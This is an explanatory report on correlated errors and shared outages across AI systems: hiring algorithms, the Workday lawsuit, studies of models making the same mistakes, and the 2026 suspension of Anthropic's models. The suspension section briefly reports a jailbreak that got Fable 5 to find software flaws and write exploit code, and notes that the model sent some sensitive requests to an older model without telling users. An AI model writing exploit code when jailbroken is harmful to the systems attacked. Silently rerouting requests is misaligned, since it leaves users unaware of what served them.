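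Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% were rejected by all four. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, only about 3% would have been. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (about 21 people) were rejected by all ten. The researchers also made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and found that more people were rejected everywhere than chance predicts at every number of applications.

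Differences between applicants could produce this excess even without a shared vendor. Suppose four employers review applicants independently. Half the applicants are strong and have a 20% chance of rejection at each employer, while the other half are weak and have a 60% chance. If every applicant had the average chance of 40%, all four employers would reject 2.6% of applicants. Because the chances differ, they would actually reject 6.6%.

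Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants ignored by every company they applied to was close to what would be expected by chance. Among applicants with two applications, for example, it was 58.2%, against an expected 57.7%. But Kline and colleagues had deliberately made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing, so there were no weak ones for every company to turn down. The difference between the two datasets could come from the shared vendor, real differences between applicants, or both. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

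Still, sharing probably accounts for part of the excess. At least 42 of the models served more than one employer, so an applicant who failed at one employer would automatically fail at any other that used the same model, if both applications used the same game results. Few people applied to two employers that shared a model, but pymetrics also reused each person's game results for up to 330 days. Someone who played badly because they were ill could be judged on those results in every application during that time, even if each employer had its own model.

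The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for every job, so the researchers limited each person to positions linked through shared applicants to the ones they had actually applied for. A person then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendations below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets the application to a human recruiter, so the number needed to get a job is higher.

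Models from the same vendor also differed in how they treated racial groups. US regulators look more closely at a hiring process if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which is well within the limit. But 10.6% of the individual positions with enough data fell outside it for Black applicants, who sent about a quarter of their applications to those positions. These figures cover only people who stated their race, but they are a reason to test each position's model separately instead of relying on the vendor's average.

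### The lawsuit against Workday

Courts are now considering whether applicants can hold a shared vendor responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a federal case in California, the plaintiffs allege that screening tools from the personnel software company Workday discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports that the original plaintiff says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him.

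Mobley, the original plaintiff, argues that Workday is liable as the employers' agent, rather than as an employer itself. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that in July 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants could join. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained, the standard at this stage is low, and the court examines the evidence more strictly later.

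The case has now reached that later stage. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs want to add nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject those classes and break up the group bringing the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for March 9, 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

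Much of the dispute is about whether these applicants faced the same algorithm. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* warns employers that courts may treat a screening system as one "unified policy" even if its customers use it differently. Workday counters that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them, and that the employers' recruiters decide whom to reject.

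Workday also says that 112 of the employers named in the plaintiffs' statements had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. If so, fewer than one in five of these employers used the disputed tools. The total number of organisations that use Workday's software, more than 11,500, would then greatly overstate how many screen applicants in the same way.

Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection or silence whatever software the employer uses. A useful comparison would need interview rates for similar applicants at each group of employers, broken down by age and race. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages.

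Even a victory for the plaintiffs would help only some of the people a shared algorithm excludes. Someone rejected by ten employers because of the same misleading game score has a discrimination claim only if the score disadvantages a legally protected group. US regulators would also have trouble noticing the pattern, because the yearly totals that large employers send them on the make-up of their workforce don't show whether ten companies turned down the same person.

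## How often different AI models make the same mistake

The employers in pymetrics' records all screened applicants with one vendor's models. Using several vendors would have helped applicants only if the vendors' models made different mistakes.

Suppose two firms use different models, and each model errs on 10% of cases. If the errors are independent, both models err on 1% of cases. If the models always err together, both err on 10%. The *correlation* ρ places a pair of models between these extremes. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. For two models with the same error rate *p*,

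share of cases on which both err = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

A *correlated failure* is an error or interruption that affects several firms together more often than chance would predict. If two models each make errors in 10% of cases, both will be wrong in 1% of cases when their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

### Competing products that fail on the same cases

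Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared commercial AI products from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies between 2020 and 2022. They compared three competing products on each of three tasks: recognising spoken commands, identifying emotions in photographs of faces, and judging whether a text was favourable. In each of the eleven datasets, all three products erred on the same items more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

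In one set of recordings of spoken digits, for example, the three products got 22%, 26% and 47% of the items wrong. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent.

Improvements mostly helped customers who could already have got the right result from a competitor. When a product improved, both competitors had been wrong on only 10% of the items it newly got right, although such items made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. One of Amazon's products corrected 303 errors in a year, and for each of them at least one competitor had already been right.

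People also make the same mistakes as each other. Toups and colleagues found that, on a set of skin images, dermatologists succeeded and failed on the same images even more consistently than AI models did. So a firm that replaces its experts with AI isn't necessarily replacing independent errors with shared ones.

### Hundreds of language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how often language models make the same mistake. It used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

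| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if they guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The last column assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, which exaggerates the gap. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and they attract 70%, 20% and 10% of errors. Two independent models that both err will then pick the same wrong answer 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time. The 60% figure also doesn't measure how often both models err.

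Models from different companies shared only slightly fewer mistakes than models from the same company. With other characteristics held constant, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more often on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, or underlying design, added 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often.

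Some models from different suppliers may differ only in name. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. If the models do share an origin, a customer who bought both for safety would have had no way to know.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

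Models can fail together simply because some questions are hard, much as employers with separate hiring systems may all reject the same weak applicant. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) analysed the same two leaderboards, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models then agreed slightly less than expected. On Hugging Face, some of the excess agreement remained, and it varied with who had developed the models.

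The Helm result is hard to interpret because the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same false fact, they all get the question wrong, so it looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, for example, the models seemed unrelated. Their similarity appeared only after the researchers added models from other developers.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and their disagreement provided a separate measure of its difficulty. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for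 independent models of the same accuracy. Difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of that gap, though up to a third on other datasets.

Kohli also calculated an *effective number of votes*, which is much like the effective number of suppliers in a market. For *k* models with average correlation ρ, it is

*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, while ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8. The comparison favours people because the majority of the hundred people defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made wasn't counted as a mistake.

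An error in the answer key can also look like a shared mistake, since good models will agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. The effect is largest for accurate models. If 2% of a key is wrong and two models otherwise err independently, the key alone produces a correlation between their errors of about 0.23 when each model scores 92%, but only 0.04 when each scores 66%. Faulty tests could therefore explain part of the higher correlation among accurate models, but probably not all of it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, flagged 5.5% of its answer key as doubtful, and removing those items changed the models' average error by only about 5%.

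Ten models may fail on the same case because it is hard or because they all learned the same falsehood. The cause makes no difference to a firm's customers, but it affects the remedy. Buying a different model helps little if the case is too hard for every model, but a model built in another way may not have learned the falsehood.

### Tests of more recent models

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three more capable models from competing developers: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model correctly picked the better of two answers to a question 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as would be expected by chance.

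Changing developer made almost no difference to the correlation. With three Google models added to the comparison, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 among Google's own. Most businesses that buy AI pay Anthropic, OpenAI or both, so the correlation between leading developers' models matters most to them.

The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, which were right about two-thirds of the time. Adding five of these small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the first three leading models alone. Adding a weaker model can give a firm more independence, but it may reduce accuracy.

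Forecasts seem to be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. However, correlations between forecasting errors need careful interpretation, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. For example, two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

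Leading models do not err together in every comparison. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had the best scores on 62 tasks, and their deviations were almost uncorrelated (0.12). A group of lower-scoring models had an average correlation of 0.90. The similarity between two models evidently depends a good deal on the task.

### Similar answers to open questions

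Much business writing has no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and reported on 25 of the models in detail. Each model responded to each request 50 times. When responses from two different models were compared using a standard score of similarity in meaning, the average for each pair of models was between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

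Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that two answers to the same request will always be somewhat alike. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the similarity score of 0.8 that the earlier study took as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often, so this baseline similarity explains only part of the effect. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

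If all the shops in a market publish similar, dull product descriptions, they may find it harder to stand out. But customers still learn what the product does, so this isn't a failure in the sense that a misread contract is. These results are more worrying for work such as planning or coming up with investment ideas, where several firms could act on the same suggestion at once.

### Why the models are alike

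Nobody has shown how much each possible cause contributes, partly because developers keep the details of training secret. The most obvious candidate is **shared training data**. Developers use much of the same public text, so a false claim that many websites repeat can end up in all their models. Experiments by Bommasani and colleagues on models trained on the same people's records support this, but those models were small.

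A developer can also train a model on **another model's output**, and the new model may learn the old one's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the similar answers but did not test it. *Culture in the Code* (2026) cites research in which repeated training on AI-generated data made a single line of models lose variety over time, an effect known as model collapse. That research does not show that rival developers' models come to share errors.

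Similar training methods may also lead models to make the same mistakes. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' output was less varied than their training data, and that this was hard to correct. One possible cause is the later stage of training, in which developers reward answers that people or other models prefer. But when Hossain and colleagues gave three small models extra training of this kind, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The experiment was far smaller than a commercial training run, so it doesn't rule out this cause.

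Shared benchmarks could have a similar effect. If all developers check their models on the same tests, they will tend to fix the weaknesses those tests reveal and leave the others. This is plausible, but the studies of shared errors don't test it.

### What correlation does to the risk

Suppose ten firms use ten models to assess the same cases, and each model errs on 10% of them. The firms make one error per case between them on average, whatever the correlation. What changes is the variance, a measure of how widely the number of errors swings from case to case:

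variance = 10*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + 9ρ).

The variance in the number of firms that err on a case is 0.9 if their errors are independent and 4.95 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. With correlated errors, there are more cases where no firm errs and a few where many firms err at once.

Correlation between errors doesn't change the average harm if harm adds up firm by firm. But if harm grows with the square of the number of firms that err together, the average is about three times as large at a correlation of 0.5 as when errors are independent (5.95 units instead of 1.9). The spread also matters to an insurer that covers all ten firms and has to pay their claims in the same week.

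Shared mistakes matter much less to any one firm than to the industry as a whole, because a firm's own losses are the same whether or not its rivals err too. A firm therefore has little reason to pay more for an unusual model to make the industry safer. A manager who worries about blame might even prefer to make the same mistakes as other firms.

Two groups of models can have the same error rates and the same correlation between pairs, yet differ in how often every model fails at once. For the ten firms at a correlation of 0.5, if every model fails on the same one case in 19 or so and the remaining errors are independent, all ten err on 5.3% of cases. If cases instead vary continuously in difficulty (following a beta distribution), all ten err on only 1.3%.

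Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly counted the questions that every model failed. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. An estimate from pairwise correlations had put this share at about 2.1%. The models never all failed the same multiple-choice science question, because some model can usually guess correctly when given options. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, every model failed the same ten.

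In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, language models rated 60 résumés for a job, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same people and left out 75%. Using different models therefore greatly reduced the share left out, although the models' ratings were far from independent. Some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuited to the job, and the simulation let one person get many interviews.

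*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* points out that if all employers use the same algorithm, fewer people may start with any chance of a job, even when the number who end up without one stays the same.

Correlation also affects the average error rate when firms use one model to check another's work, which is a common practice. Suppose an error gets through only if both models make it, and each model has an error rate of 10%. Errors then get through in 1% of cases if the models' errors are independent, and in 5.5% if their correlation is 0.5.

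### How well tests predict business errors

A benchmark counts every wrong answer equally, but a business may tolerate a hundred clumsy emails and lose a client over one wrong figure in a contract. Models could share many trivial errors but few costly ones, or the reverse. Multiple-choice tests also limit models to the same few wrong answers, which exaggerates how alike their errors are. But answer options also make it less likely that every model gets a question wrong, and most business tasks don't have them. A firm could learn more by running several models on its own past cases and counting the costly errors they share.

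Better models also err less often, so two of them can err together on fewer cases even if their errors are more correlated. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the five small models erred on about 34% of cases, with a correlation of 0.20. A typical pair would both err on 16% of cases, by the formula for two models. The three leading models had a much higher correlation but erred on only 8% of cases, so a pair of them would both err on about 5%.

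*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that choosing models from different families did little by itself to reduce shared mistakes. The study read each model's verdicts on true and false claims from its internal activity. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A firm choosing a second model should probably look first at how often that model makes mistakes.

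Combining models that write differently may reduce shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by checking how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' responses together. Models with less in common by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten sets of tests. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for such differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

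Firms also add variety through their own prompts and data. Prompts alone seem to add little on questions with a right answer. When Kohli reworded the instructions or reversed the order of the options, the nine models were still worth about 2.2 independent votes, and asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.9. Kohli's experiments didn't test the effect of a firm's own documents, which could make more difference because two models that read different files aren't answering quite the same question.

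Human review could reduce shared errors the most. Suppose each of the ten firms whose models fail together on one case in 19 has a reviewer who catches half the errors, independently of the other reviewers. The average number of errors halves, but the share of cases on which all ten firms err falls about a thousandfold, from 5.3% to 0.005%. When every model fails, five firms would still err on average. The benefit is smaller if the reviewers all miss the same plausible mistakes or approve whatever the model outputs.

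## The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models and other shared interruptions

Everyone notices within minutes when a shared AI model stops working, but months can pass before anyone notices that many firms' models are making the same mistake. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer because a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them. Fable 5, the one on general sale, returned on July 1.

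### What the government ordered

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong protection against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had less and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power and owns shares in it, found a *jailbreak* (a way past a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also brought it up on June 11, during a call with White House officials about something else, and spoke to the Treasury secretary the same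 day.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) describes it as a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. American export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as a "deemed export", even within the same office, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

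American citizens could legally have kept using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and faced penalties if it broke the order, so it disabled both models for everyone. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but the risk of penalties is enough to explain the shutdown.

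Anthropic's other models stayed available. Anthropic's direct customers lost access to Fable 5, and so did firms that bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so using several clouds was no protection.

On June 26 the government let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services the next day, with cloud platforms to follow. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

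Fable 5 came back with a new filter that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. The filter does so in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. A firm that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to test it again.

Customers had two other complaints about Fable 5 that week, both unrelated to the order. Anthropic required their data to be retained for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Until June 11, according to Tech Jack Solutions, the model also passed some sensitive requests to Opus 4.8 without notifying the user.

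### What is still disputed

Anthropic and the government disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 security executives and experts also urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

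Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic had any warning. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Nolan's source close to Anthropic described a sudden demand on June 12 to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. Both could be true if the official was referring to those 90 minutes. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Rep. Liccardo and three other members of Congress asked when officials first raised their concerns and whether they had asked for a voluntary pause.

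In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's part in the order. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

The lack of published criteria is a problem for customers as well as for Anthropic. A firm can use a cloud service's past record to estimate how often the service will fail, but it has almost no basis for estimating the chance of another order like this.

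### What customers did without the models

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it was suspended, so few firms could have come to depend on it. Most could go back to the model they had used the week before. The suspension is therefore much better evidence of what happens when firms lose an improvement than of what would happen if they lost a system that had run their work for years.

Some customers still said the suspension hurt them. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and whose programmers include Canadians working from Canada, sued the US government on June 23. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and said the order had sidelined its engineers, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). A company asking a court to act quickly has good reason to describe its losses in strong terms,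 and the article gives no figure for them.

Legion also argued that, in such a competitive field, it could never regain the ground it lost. This would be more convincing if Anthropic had cut off Legion alone. Competitors that used Fable 5 lost it on the same evening, so Legion fell behind only those that were doing well with other models. A shared interruption can therefore be easier for each firm to bear, even though the industry's customers are worse off.

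A week into the shutdown, The AI Daily Brief described developers combining several models to get close to Fable 5's performance at a reasonable price. A researcher quoted in Ynetnews' *US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test* said the model had sped up her work in the day and a half she used it, and objected to losing it without warning.

The move to open-weight models is better documented, but the data is hard to interpret. OpenRouter, a service that lets more than 8 million users switch between over 400 models, recorded 25 trillion tokens (the units of text that models process) for Chinese models in the last week of June. This was more than twice the level at the end of May and 78% above the total for American models. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* links the increase to the suspension. But the figures cover all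 of OpenRouter's users, not just American firms, and the Chinese company Z.ai released a strong new model in mid-June. Models like it cost about a twentieth as much as Anthropic's latest, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that moved much of its work to Chinese models, gave cost as the reason.

Payment records show a slower change. The share of AI-buying businesses that paid for platforms offering open-weight models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to Fortune (2026). Some of that increase probably came before the suspension. Businesses also did not leave Anthropic in large numbers, since a larger share of Ramp's customers paid it in October than in May.

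Nobody appears to have published a measured estimate of the losses Anthropic's customers suffered from the suspension. Firms that went back to an older model lost only the extra value of Fable 5 for 19 days at most, which is small for most office work. The loss may have been larger for the security teams that had just received Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies, but does not measure the effect.

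### Britain asks what losing frontier models would cost

In August, the UK's Cabinet Office sought an estimate of a much larger loss. It told the business department to urgently assess what would happen to the economy and security if British consumers and firms lost access to frontier models (the most capable available). Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, adds that officials expected an answer within weeks. The request suggests that the government still had no adequate estimate two months after the suspension.

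In July a parliamentary committee warned that Britain's access to AI could be "cut off at the whim of its partners", according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026). The committee had a second example in the US government's request that OpenAI limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government cleared the model for public release on July 9, after twelve days. The request only delayed a launch, so nobody lost a model they were already using, but for several days most firms could not use the newest models from either leading developer.

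Any estimate of the loss depends mainly on what replaces the lost models and how quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that frontier models are worth £100 million a day to British firms and that the best open-weight models would provide 80% of that value. Losing the frontier models would then cost £100 million a day until everyone had switched, and £20 million a day afterwards. If switching took ten days, those days would cost £1 billion, as much as the next fifty. An estimate that compared only the quality of the two kinds of model would put the loss over those sixty days at £1.2 billion instead of £2 billion.

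The harm to security from an interruption is harder to measure in money. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) points out that frontier models are becoming more important to both attackers and defenders of computer networks. If only the defenders lose access, the harm could be far greater than the value of the work they would have done with the models.

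### A cloud outage and a faulty update

Technical faults can interrupt many firms without any government order. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the same day around the beginning of September 2026. The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026) attributes this to infrastructure the three services share. That common cause remains unproven without the developers' own incident reports.

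Coincidence is a poor explanation if the failures were serious. If each service had a serious failure on one day in fifty, independently of the others, all three would fail on the same day about once in 340 years. But if minor faults count too, and each service has a fault on one day in five, all three would have one on the same day about three times a year. Another possibility is that one service failed and its users overloaded the other two, so competitors could fail together without sharing a supplier.

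The cause of the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 is much clearer, although the outage had nothing to do with AI. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, which crashed and often crashed again when they restarted. The update disabled about 8.5 million devices, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the disabled machines belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

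CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many computers that had already crashed could not run long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one by one. A million repairs at 15 minutes each would take 250,000 hours. CrowdStrike said six days later that more than 97% of its software on Windows computers was running again. Parametrix, a firm that analyses such risks for insurers, estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

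This outage is good evidence that failures can do more harm when they happen together than when they happen separately. Thousands of firms needed technicians in the same few days, and many passengers of grounded airlines found that other airlines had the same problem. If the same computers had failed on different days over a year, firms could have repaired them faster and customers could have gone elsewhere.

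| Interruption | Cause | What could have replaced the lost service |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | A government order | Almost any other model, including Anthropic's older ones |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, September 2026 | Unconfirmed, reportedly shared infrastructure | A model running on separate infrastructure |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty software update | Computers that did not run CrowdStrike's software |

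A faulty update to an AI model would usually be easier to undo than CrowdStrike's, because the model runs in data centres and the developer can restore the previous version for everyone at once. Actions the model has already taken may be harder to reverse. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) distinguishes systems that produce information for someone to review from those that can start transactions or change business records. If a bad update led an AI agent to send the wrong refunds for a day, restoring the old version would stop the errors but would not get the money back.

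Developers can limit the damage by sending an update to a few customers first, as CrowdStrike promised to do after the outage. If it had started with 1% of the affected computers and noticed the crashes in time, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. This works for faults that show up quickly, but a model that has become slightly worse at reading contracts could pass through every stage of the release unnoticed.

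### When a second supplier helps

Buying from a second supplier protects a firm only when the two suppliers don't fail at the same time. If two services are each unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down only 0.01% of the time. But if a fifth of each one's downtime comes from a cloud they share, and their other failures are independent, both are down about 0.21% of the time. A second supplier is still worthwhile because it removes almost four-fifths of the downtime, but a firm that assumed all failures were independent would underestimate the remaining downtime by a factor of about twenty.

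Many firms probably don't know whether their suppliers share any dependencies. IBM reported in *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed* (2026) that 91% of the executives it surveyed did not fully understand their AI dependencies, and that most organisations had AI systems they could not easily change. IBM sells services that address this problem. The 91% may also include executives who understand their main dependencies well enough, since hardly anyone understands all of them.

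*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report that Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published in November 2026, distinguishes two kinds of hidden dependence. *Concentration* means that firms rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one interruption stops them all. *Correlation* means that separate systems keep running but go wrong in similar ways because they have similar data, design or decision logic.

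The difference matters because a second supplier mainly protects a firm against concentration. A firm knows to switch suppliers when a service stops, but it will find a model's wrong answer only if a person or another model checks the work. Tests of leading models suggest that the other model will often make the same mistake.

Zurich and St. Gallen based the report on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. As Business Quarter notes, it does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. It is therefore useful mainly as a guide to what firms should check. According to Cueto, the report's recommendations include tracing dependencies beyond direct suppliers and testing whether firms can continue critical work by overriding the AI or switching to an alternative.

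How much those tests are worth depends on how long the interruption lasts. Suppose a firm loses $10,000 a day when it has no model and $1,000 a day when it uses a weaker substitute. Leaving out the cost of preparing to switch, its losses would be:

| Preparation | 6-hour outage | 19-day suspension |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute | $2,500 | $190,000 |
| Substitute that takes 5 days to set up | $2,500 | $64,000 |
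| Tested substitute, ready in 1 hour | $625 | about $19,400 |

A substitute that takes five days to set up is useless in a six-hour outage, and most firms face short outages far more often than long suspensions. If the firm expects one six-hour outage a year, a tested switch saves it $1,875 a year, which might not cover the cost of testing. A hospital or a payments company could lose that much in seconds, so testing would be worth the cost.

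When a firm tests switching, it also assumes that the substitute has room for it. If one of the two leading developers failed and all its business customers moved to the second, the second would suddenly have about twice as many to serve. It would probably have to turn some away or slow the service for everyone. A hundred firms could each pass a switching test on different days and still be unable to switch when they all need to at once. Reserving capacity in advance would help, but the firm would be paying for computing power it hardly ever uses.

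A second American supplier protects a buyer less against a government cutoff than against a technical fault, because the American government could cut off both suppliers. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a research organisation in Washington, expected buyers to conclude that the government might also cut off future models from OpenAI and Google. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," said Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026).

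Open-weight models are the strongest protection against this kind of order, because nobody can recall a copy that a firm already runs on its own computers. But many firms use these models through a hosting company, which a government can still order to stop offering them. If the Chinese developers stopped publishing new models, as KrASIA's article warns they might, firms that depended on them would keep their existing copies but gradually fall behind.

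Some advice on this subject comes from companies that would benefit if firms followed it. Michael Pelosi, a manager at the Canadian AI company Cohere, said an organisation should have sole access to its own "off switch". *The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026) points out that Cohere competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. Pelosi also said that large organisations are doing only a small part of what they could with AI. If so, most of them could cope with a long interruption today, and the case for an expensive backup depends on how they use AI later.

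### What insurance can cover

Insurance can keep an interruption from bankrupting a firm, though it doesn't keep the firm working. An insurer normally relies on its customers having losses at different times. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million when its AI system fails. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so a modest reserve is enough.

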